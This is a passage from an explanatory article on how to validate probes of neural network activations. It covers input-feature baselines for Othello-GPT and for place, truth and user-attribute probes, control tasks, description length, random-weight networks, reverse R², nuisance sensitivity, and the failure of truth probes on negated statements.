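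A score below the floor is therefore weak evidence for a world model, but it doesn't show that the network lacks one, because a probe of the same network reached 98.6% with better labels. In a second analysis, adding the activations to the placement features left a linear probe's accuracy at 77% for black and white, but raised it from 81% to 99% for "mine" and "yours". Othello-GPT's activations therefore contain a good deal more than a list of who played where.

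### Places, truth and users

Garg also computed floors for three well-known findings about language models. In each case, the simple features were counts of short letter sequences in the text, plus single words and word pairs when the input was longer than a name. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because it can't be estimated here.

| Property | Floor from text | Published probe | Share of headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
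| Coordinates, places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates, places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates, places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

(The scores for places are R² and the others are accuracies. All the published probes in the table are on versions of Llama-2, the largest version in the first four rows.)

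Spelling alone predicts a place's coordinates surprisingly well, because place names in the same region often come from the same language and some of the names that Gurnee and Tegmark used contain direct clues, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still did much better than spelling for the world and the US, but not for New York City. There, the score of 0.36 was within the spelling baseline's margin of error, and the smaller Llama-2-7b scored 0.22, which was below the baseline. Many of the New York names include a borough or a number, so this result gives no reason to think that the model has a map of the city.

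In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent true and false statements along a single direction in their activations. They trained probes on collections of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers. Garg found that wording predicted truth little better than chance for most of these collections. For the number comparisons, however, it predicted truth with 97% to 99% accuracy, because a statement that begins with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true.

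Testing a probe on a different collection from the one it was trained on removes most of these cues. A text classifier trained on number comparisons did no better than chance on statements about Spanish–English translation, whereas the published probes got 97% right. High accuracy on a new collection is much stronger evidence than a high score within one collection.

Transfer tests can also show that a probe has learned the cue. When Garg trained the text classifier on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it got every one wrong, because the same cue now indicated the opposite answer. The published probe on Llama-2-13b scored 7% on this test, so it had probably learned much the same cue, though the probe on the 70b model scored 55%.

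Chen, Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat could identify a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Text classifiers reached 92% to 98%, and every probe was within the margin of error of the corresponding classifier. Language models generated the conversations by playing users with a given attribute, and they included clues to that attribute in what the user said. Such data can't show whether the model represents its user's attributes. Testing that would require conversations in which the attribute matters but the wording doesn't reveal it.

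### The floor decides the question

Changing O, the set of simple input features used to compute the floor, can reverse the verdict on a probe. In Othello, the linear black/white probe recovers 33% of the headroom above a floor based only on move number and location, but it scores below the placement floor. Both results are correct because they compare the same score with different floors.

At the extreme, a researcher could put the whole list of moves into O. The floor would then equal the ceiling, leaving no headroom, and by the data-processing argument no probe on any network could show anything. A floor is useful only because O leaves out some information, and the researcher has to justify leaving that information out.

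The text floors have a related complication. The letter sequences in a place name nearly identify it, and a table of names and coordinates would then give the right answer. The floor would therefore be near 1 by the formal definition. Garg's estimate of 0.61 is lower because a decoder can't learn such a table from the probe's training examples when the test names are new. The comparison therefore measures how much easier it is to learn coordinates from the activations than from the spelling. This is sensible to measure, but the result depends on the decoder and the number of examples as well as on what O contains.

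Better decoders can therefore raise a floor. With the recency features and the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear decoder reached 57% and the best nonlinear one 66%. Richer features can raise it too. Apart from the distance to the last move, Garg's Othello features describe only the square's own history. An opponent's move next to a disc makes a flip more likely, so a decoder that also had the history of neighbouring squares should beat 81% without fully replaying the game.

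The effect could be large, but measuring it would require a test. If crude rules of this kind reached 95% accuracy, the probe's 98.6% would recover 72% of the headroom, but if they reached 98%, it would recover only 30%. Garg acknowledges that a floor with approximate flips would be higher.

The condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a "learned" world model calls for a slightly different test, in which a linear decoder is trained on the full list of moves. This would show whether the board is just as easy to read from the raw input as from the model's activations. Garg's summaries of individual squares do not show this.

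Other errors make the network look worse. Setting the ceiling to 1 for places and truth assumes that a perfect score is possible. If it isn't, a positive share comes out too low. The normalized score also becomes erratic when the headroom is tiny. For user attributes, differences of a few percentage points produced shares from 0.27 down to −1.17, so Garg compares the accuracies directly.

Garg recommends that researchers choose O before they look at any probe scores and report several floors when there is no obvious choice. The second recommendation matters more, because it shows readers which explanations cannot fully account for a result. Some recent studies already include one text-based baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described. Chance was 10%, but a classifier based on word frequencies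 reached 54.6%. The probe closed only about a fifth of the gap between that classifier and 100% accuracy.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) probed five language models for features of a story that affect blame, such as whether a character acted intentionally. Their probes beat a word-frequency classifier across most layers in three of the models. The paper does not claim this for the two smallest models.

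### Could nearby moves explain the board layout?

All the floors so far use features of a single input. A network can also learn statistical patterns from its whole training set, and some of these patterns look a lot like maps.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied simple word-embedding models such as word2vec. These models learn one fixed vector per word, using only how often pairs of words appear near each other. If P*ᵢⱼ* is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear together and P*ᵢ* is the overall frequency of word *i*, the vectors capture the main patterns in a table whose entries are approximately

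M*ᵢⱼ* ≈ log(P*ᵢⱼ* / P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*).

Karkada and colleagues proved that if M*ᵢⱼ* depends only on the distance between two places, the vectors vary in smooth waves across the map. A linear probe can combine these waves to recover the coordinates. The same reasoning explains why the months form a circle. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

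The probes for world coordinates recovered 77% of the headroom above spelling, but the extra information might come from a fairly simple feature of text, which is that writers tend to mention nearby places together. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise warn that if a network's input already consisted of co-occurrence statistics, that input would contain a rough linear model of geography before the network did anything.

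The Othello study by Yuan and Søgaard is open to a similar explanation. To avoid the weaknesses of probes, they compared models with each other instead. They looked for a linear map between the last-layer activations of two of their seven models at a time, using the same games for both. One version of the method used matching positions from 1,000 games, and another used no matches. On random games, the mapped activations had cosine similarities of 73% to 97%. They also compared the vectors for individual squares. In the examples they show, the vector nearest to a predicted move belonged to an adjacent square. They concluded that the models had learned the layout of the board.

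Othello's rules make this likely even for a model that doesn't track the discs. A legal move has to touch an opponent's disc, so play spreads outwards from the centre and successive moves tend to be close together. After any of Black's four possible opening moves, for example, White has three legal replies, two of which (67%) touch the disc Black has just placed. If White could play on any of the 59 empty squares, only six (10%) would touch it.

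Since 99% of the random games use all 60 squares, any two moves appear together in almost every game. The relevant pattern is therefore which moves come close together within a game. Short stretches of play contain that pattern, so by Karkada and colleagues' argument, a word2vec-style model trained on them should place neighbouring squares near each other in its embedding space.

This is an inference, and the theory does not fit Othello exactly. It assumes that no location is special, whereas an Othello game starts in the centre and reaches the corners late. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to many other kinds of symmetry, but that helps only a little. The starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and these symmetries are too few to determine the arrangement of 60 squares.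 It therefore has to rest on the rough tendency of nearby squares to be played at around the same time. One could test the argument by training word2vec on the same games and checking whether its nearest neighbours are also adjacent squares. Yuan and Søgaard report no such baseline.

The similarity between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yuan and Søgaard compared versions trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, their top predictions were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% after training on the full dataset. Models that break the rules this often are unlikely to share an accurate representation of the board. They might instead share something simpler, such as the move number, the last few moves or a preference for certain next moves, and the last layer has to encode that preference in any case. The abstract also mentions up to 99% accuracy at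 identifying board positions without supervision, but the tables contain only error rates for moves and similarities between models.

Co-occurrence could at most explain the layout of the board, not its state. A fixed vector for D4 can record that the square is next to D3, but not who owns the disc on D4, because the owner changes during the game. Information about which squares are neighbours is therefore not enough to produce the 98.6% accuracy for "mine" and "yours", which remains the stronger result.

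## Can the probe, or a random network, supply the structure by itself?

Garg's floors compare a probe with simple features of the input, but a probe could beat all of them even if the network didn't compute the board state. As Mitchell first suspected, the probe might learn from its labels to reconstruct the board from a plain record of the moves. Or the network might mix its input in so many ways that a weighted sum of the results can match almost any property, with or without training. Researchers test the first explanation with labels that the network can't have learned, and the second by probing networks with random weights.

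### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same everywhere, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have encoded these tags, because they didn't exist when it was trained, so the probe had to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

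| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost anything. Shrinking it to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large nonlinear probe was slightly more accurate with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%).

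Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes exploit it there.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, not that it did. The random-tag score also depends on the network, because a probe can't memorise a tag for a word it can't recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after testing a method that replaces the classifier with a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. A highly selective probe could still be reading something correlated with the property, although *Understanding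 AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes a probe to become accurate. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

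L = *t*₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₊₁ | *x*ᵢ₊₁),

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels *y*ᵢ₊₁ in the next block, given their activations *x*ᵢ₊₁. If the activations contain the property in an orderly form, the probe needs few examples and the code is short. Random tags keep the code long because the probe has to learn each word separately.

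Accuracy was misleading for ELMo's bottom layer, which ignores context. The probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. One layer up, the description lengths were 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe designs for the bottom layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second version of the method, which directly counts the probe's weights as part of the description length, gave similar results.

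### Is a simpler probe a better one?

Both methods reward probes that don't have to do much work. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the opposite policy. If the goal is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and the activations R, every probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a lower loss and so gives a tighter bound, which means that researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex. On this view, asking whether the network encodes a property or the probe has learned the task is a "false dichotomy".

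Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction is valid even in information-theoretic terms. They also showed that Pimentel and colleagues' control, which compares the activations with a version stripped of context, is equivalent to a control task for choosing probes. The two criteria largely agreed in experiments.

A probe can be too powerful or too simple to be a good test. Pimentel and colleagues argue that an ideal probe's score describes the language, not the network. But *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) showed that a strict preference for simple probes gives absurd results too. With very simple probes, a representation that records only a word's identity beats BERT at part-of-speech tagging, because that identity is the best single clue to the tag. The paper recommends reporting the best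 accuracy at each level of probe complexity, and using harder tasks such as parsing whole sentences, where BERT has a wide lead. It also points out that a description length that includes the probe's weights depends on a prior over those weights, and a researcher could choose a prior that favours a particular probe.

Control tasks and description length are both still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random tag to each word, as Hewitt and Liang did, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses description length. Other researchers design the control labels around what their own probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier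 states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Redefining a program's instructions

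Random labels are a poor control for properties that follow from rules, such as who owns a disc. They follow no rule, so a probe that fails to learn them might still be able to learn the real rules. Jin and Rinard (2023) therefore replaced the real rules with different ones in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

They trained a transformer on programs in Karel, a teaching language whose instructions move a robot around a grid, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up markers. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of starting and final grids, but never the grids in between. After training, the network wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new sets of grids. They then used probes to try to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction.

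The rival explanation is that the activations contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe learns to run the program. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations but changed what the instructions meant. They ran each program again under the new meanings and trained a new probe to predict the resulting states from the original activations. If the probe interprets a list, the instruction names are arbitrary, so learning that "turnRight" means "turn left" should be no harder than learning the original meaning. But if the activations already contain the robot's state under the original meanings, the new probe has to convert that state into a different one, and its accuracy should fall.

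| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

(Each score combines the accuracies for position, direction and obstacle, in percent.)

Accuracy fell in every case, and fell further when the new meanings were less like the old ones. But a fall is informative only if the new rules are no harder than the old ones, and the first study didn't check this.

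Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, worked out what a fair comparison requires. Let M be the real rules, M′ the alternative rules, and acc(A, B) the accuracy of a probe with labels from rules B on a network trained on text from rules A. The network's contribution is the accuracy that would disappear if the network had learned from a world with different rules:

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

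Measuring this directly would mean training a second network. It is much cheaper to keep the network and retrain only the probe, which gives acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). The alternative rules are a valid baseline if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

The first condition excludes alternatives that are simply harder to learn and probe. The second ensures that the easier measurement subtracts at least as much as the direct one, so it can't overstate the network's contribution, and a positive result means the network must have contributed something. Exchanging the meanings of "move", "turn left" and "turn right" meets both conditions by symmetry, because either language would be equally easy for a network to learn from scratch.

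The first study's full reassignment fails this test. It changed the two marker instructions, which never affect the robot's position or direction, into turns, so the new states were probably harder to work out. The network had also been given the final grids, which came from the original rules and might have given the original probe an advantage. The 2024 study used random programs, hid the final grids and swapped only the three movement instructions. Accuracy still fell for all three kinds of probe.

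A high score could be misleading. Probes with two hidden layers scored about 58% on states at program steps that had never appeared as final grids in the training text, and about 51% on states at steps that had. But the falls in accuracy were about 7 points for the first group and 15 for the second, so the lower score was better evidence that the network had learned something. The falls are minimum estimates, so we can't attribute the remaining accuracy to the probe.

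When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was no more than noise. They attributed this to the similarity of the labels, since the swap usually just produces a mirror image of the robot's path. The small drops for the same swap in the first study are therefore weak evidence, but this result doesn't show that the activations contain only a list.

The method needs a domain whose rules someone can rewrite. That is easier in Othello than in English, where it is hard to say what the language would look like if "dog" were an adverb. A researcher could replay each Othello game under a rule that flips discs only along horizontal and vertical lines, then train a new nonlinear probe on the same activations. With fewer flips, the new board should be easier to work out from a list of moves. If the new probe were still less accurate than the original, that would suggest that the network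 had computed some of the original flips itself.

The test is less important for the linear "mine" and "yours" probe, because a weighted sum can't replay a game from a list of moves. But the probe can still combine whatever the network computes, even if the network's weights are random.

### What random weights can do

Probes often score surprisingly well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but used random weights to combine them across the sentence. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% on the first layer of the trained one.

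Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with another dataset and a nonlinear probe. Accuracy was 91.3% with word vectors alone, 95.7% with random layers on top, and 97.8% with trained layers. Random layers thus supplied 4.4 of the 6.5 points that context added, or 68%. Voita and Titov consider description length much better than accuracy at telling trained networks from random ones, but its advantage is unclear in their results for this task. Random layers supplied 62% of the saving in bits with the block-by-block code and 77% with the code that also counts the probe's weights.

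Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random networks can do so well. Suppose that an input *x* has *k* properties, or factors, *z*(*x*), and that a network computes *d* random features of it, *f*(*x*). If

*d* ≥ *k*K²R² / (εδ),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ there are weights W for which

E‖W*f*(*x*) − *z*(*x*)‖² ≤ ε.

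K limits the size of each feature, and R limits how complicated the factors are as functions of the input, measured by how hard they are to build from features of this kind. A linear probe can read any factors of limited complexity from a random network to any desired accuracy, if the network is wide enough.

The proof relies on random sampling, as an opinion poll does. Each factor equals a weighted average over all the features the network could have drawn. A network's *d* features are a random sample of these, so their weighted average estimates the factor, with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*.

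The proposition shows that suitable weights exist, but not that a probe could find them from a limited number of examples. The required width also grows with the square of R. In Othello, who owns a disc can depend on a long chain of flips, which probably makes R very large, so 512 random features may be far too few.

### Predicting activations from factors

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed the point through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small nonlinear network. Some networks kept their random weights, while others were trained to output the coordinates. Once the width reached about 100, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from both the random and the trained networks.

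The difference shows up when the prediction runs the other way. Reverse R² is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the factors can predict:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖*f* − W_rev*z* − μ‖² / E‖*f* − E*f*‖²,

where W_rev and μ are the best-fitting weights and constant.

| Network, width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
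| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The activations form an almost flat copy of the square in the network trained with the penalty, but a curved surface in the random network. The probe can still recover both coordinates from the curved surface, although most of the variation in those activations is not linearly related to the coordinates.

A low reverse R² can also mean that the variance is spread over many directions, so a few factors could never explain much of it. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore divide reverse R² by a ceiling. For *r* independent factors, the ceiling is the share of variance in the *r* directions along which the activations vary most (the leading principal components). They also add spectral concentration, which rescales those *r* directions to equal variance and measures how well the factors predict them. It separated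 the simulated networks less well at large widths, reaching 0.71 for the widest random network. Their other added diagnostic trains a probe under one set of conditions and tests it under another.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues tested real networks on cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, whose positions gave 12 factors. They rendered the scenes in underwater and Western styles. The table compares three pretrained vision models with random versions of the same networks.

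| Model (pretrained / random) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

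For the transformers DINOv3 and CLIP, the reverse scores separate pretrained from random networks much more clearly than the forward scores do. But for ResNet-50, an older kind of network, the random version decodes positions slightly better than the pretrained one and transfers better to the other style. Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their counts because they didn't calibrate the random version's normalisation layers.

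The forward scores for random networks also depend on how carefully researchers tune the probe. The random DINOv3 scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. A researcher who tunes the probe for the trained network and reuses those settings on the random one could greatly exaggerate what training achieved.

Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers fall between a random feature map and a representation dominated by the factors. Results were similar for photographs of faces, where pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random ones reached 7% to 11%.

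But a high reverse score doesn't show that a network has learned anything. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, DINOv3 with random weights had a reverse R² of 0.61, while the pretrained one had only 0.09. On the cartoon scenes, even the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, gave a forward R² of 0.995 and 42% of the ceiling, both higher than the pretrained DINOv3. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore doesn't replace comparing it with its input.

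### Do the factors have to dominate?

Kutluozen and colleagues say that a network has a "linear world model" of some factors if

*f*(*x*) = W*z̃*(*x*) + μ + ε(*x*),

where *z̃* is the factors rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with them and has at most σ² times their share of the variance. A small σ² means that the factors dominate the activations. This is stricter than linear decodability, but it says nothing about the rules by which a state changes or about whether the network uses the factors, so it isn't a world model in the sense used here.

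A network can also encode and use a factor without meeting this definition. Suppose two factors each contribute a variance of 1 to a layer and everything else contributes 0.02. Reverse R² is then 2/2.02, or 0.99. If we divide the activations along the two factor directions by 10 and multiply the weights that read them in the next layer by 10, every output stays the same, provided nothing between the layers renormalises the activations. A linear probe can still recover both factors perfectly, but their variance has fallen from 2 to 0.02, so reverse R² falls to 0.50. Dividing and multiplying by 100 instead would lower it to 0.01.

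In a milder case from the simulation, the network trained without a penalty output both coordinates almost perfectly, yet its reverse R² was 0.78. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that low scores rule out only a linear world model as they define it, and that their measures underrate factors encoded in low-variance directions or along a curve. They don't expect general-purpose models to meet the definition, since such models have many other things to represent.

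Reverse R² would help measure how much of Othello-GPT's activity the board accounts for, but it can't show whether the network encodes the board. Testing whether random weights could explain the linear probe's success requires probing an untrained copy of the network with the labels "mine" and "yours". The small gap that Li and colleagues found between trained and untrained networks is little evidence on this question, because their linear probes predicted colour, which a linear probe can't read from the trained network either.

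## Does the score track the intended concept or something correlated with it?

A probe can predict better than any simple feature of the input, on a network that clearly learned something, and still detect the wrong property, because many properties occur together in real data. People who like a restaurant's food tend to like its service, and true statements tend to be widely believed. A probe trained to detect one property in such a pair may detect the other, or a mixture of both.

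### Two perfect scores

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof that even perfect accuracy can't rule out a mixture. Let T be the target and N the nuisance attribute, each equal to 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1.

Suppose that T is 1 if a reviewer liked the service, N is 1 if the reviewer liked the food, and α is 0.5.

| Service | Food | s₁ | s₂ |
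| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |

A cut-off at 0.75 perfectly separates good service from bad with either score. Both scores also have an AUROC of 1. AUROC, a common measure of probe performance, is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But if someone rewrites a review to change only the opinion of the food, s₁ stays the same and s₂ moves by 0.5, half as much as it would if only the opinion of the service changed.

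The discriminant test is to hold the service fixed and compare reviews that differ on the food. Among reviews that praise the service, s₂ is always higher when the food was good too. Testing only on reviews where food and service disagree wouldn't expose this problem, since 1 is still greater than 0.5. The effect of food on the score is harmless if the score is only used to sort reviews like these, but it could mislead a restaurant that uses the score to see whether its service has improved since it hired a new chef.

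### Equally accurate probes, unequal sensitivity

To see how much real probes differ in this way, Klein trained them on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and nuisance. For each pair and model, Klein trained 70 standard linear probes, using ten recipes at each of seven layers. In the main condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the training examples. This is close to the natural rate in one of the datasets, a collection of biographies in which 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

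Klein then used test texts edited to change only the nuisance. Crowd workers had already written such edits for the restaurant reviews. For the other datasets, a language model made the edits. It swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each biography, and it reworded phrases in product reviews, for example changing "doesn't work" to "fails". A probe's nuisance sensitivity is the average shift in its score after these edits, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A shift counts as positive if it is in the direction that the training correlation would produce. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. The score s₂ above has a sensitivity of 0.5.

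The table gives the results for Qwen. "Equivalent probes" are those whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target / nuisance | Sensitivity of equivalent probes | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen on conflict cases | Conflict cases, erasure allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse / gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
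| Negative review / negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score five-sixths of the way to the other class for the most sensitive of the equivalent restaurant probes. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The equivalent restaurant probes on Gemma were less sensitive, but their scores still moved by 0.25 to 0.63.

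Accuracy did not reliably identify which probes were sensitive. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews to +0.38 for biographies, both on Gemma. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't identify them either. All the most accurate restaurant probes responded correctly to edits that changed the opinion of the service, with scores moving by 0.84 to 1.19 times the gap between classes, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

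### What balanced data and better selection repair

Most of the sensitivity came from the probes' training data. When Klein balanced the training examples so that the nuisance no longer predicted the target, the most accurate probes for biographies and product reviews had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero.

The product reviews also show that a probe can pick up a nuisance that has no natural link with the target. Negative reviews contain negations about twice as often as positive ones, but first-person wording is equally common in both. Yet when the training sample tied each nuisance to the target equally strongly, the probes picked up first-person wording at least as much as negation. A researcher can therefore create a nuisance by accident when collecting examples.

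Balancing worked less well for restaurants, where the most accurate probes on Qwen still had sensitivities of up to 0.28. This may be partly because the directions for food and service in Qwen's activations had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that follows one partly follows the other. The best AUROC for Qwen also fell from 0.966 to 0.924. Klein tested each probe on data with the same correlation as its training set, so opinions about the food probably contributed to the higher figure.

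Without balanced training data, a researcher can still choose among probes more carefully. One of Klein's criteria is AUROC on conflict cases, where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service but complain about the food. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Choosing probes by this criterion lowered sensitivity in the three settings where the usual choice was sensitive, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Results improved further with another kind of probe, which first erases from the activations the directions that vary with the nuisance when the target is fixed. But a restaurant probe chosen this way still had a sensitivity of 0.34 on Qwen, and none of these methods protects against a nuisance that nobody has thought of.

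### Can language models check the edits?

The sensitivity figures depend on the quality of the edits. Klein used an edit only if two language models approved it, and their agreement was poor to moderate. Human labels for the restaurant reviews suggest that the filter helped, since 94% of approved edits were correct, compared with 83% of all those checked. But it also rejected half of the correct edits. When all 210 restaurant edits were used instead of the 86 approved ones, the range for Qwen's most accurate probes rose from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15, so the exact sizes of the restaurant effects are uncertain, though the ranking of the probes changed little.

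The negation edits are the least trustworthy. Two other language models checked a sample of the approved ones and flagged 12% to 22% as faulty, often because the opinion had become stronger or weaker. Changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but also makes the criticism stronger, and a good sentiment probe should respond to that change in strength.

Othello avoids this difficulty because a game engine can compute both the target and the nuisance exactly. One plausible nuisance for a board probe is which player placed a disc, since that player often still owns it. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" must read more than that, because it scored far above Garg's placement floor.

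An exact edit is also possible because different orders of moves sometimes lead to the same position with the same player to move. Swapping one order for another changes the discs' history but not who owns them, so a valid probe's scores should barely change.

### Truth and the word "not"

Probes for truth have a longer history of tracking the wrong property. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's activations for true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies. The probes also worked on topics they weren't trained on, which suggested that they detected a general representation of truth.

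Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and noticed that the statements contained almost no negations, so they wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on other topics were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on the negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53%–60%.

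The algebra is like that of the disc colours in Othello. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, let *p* be +1 without a negation and −1 with one, and let *a* be +1 if the things mentioned really go together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do, and −1 if they don't. Then *t* = *p* × *a*. Without negations, *p* is always +1, so *t* and *a* are equal and no amount of such data can distinguish them. A probe that read only *a* would get negated facts right about as often as it got plain facts wrong, which is 17% to 19% of the time. The actual probes did better, so they can't have read only *a*.

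Later work largely solved the negation problem. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported a classifier that was 94% accurate on simple statements. They found two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth with or without a negation and another whose relation to truth reverses when a statement contains "not".

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the balance between these directions depends on the layer. They trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated plain statements almost perfectly but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, so the use of early layers doesn't explain the original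 failure. Their model was older and their probes were nonlinear, and either difference might matter.

### When does a truth probe measure belief?

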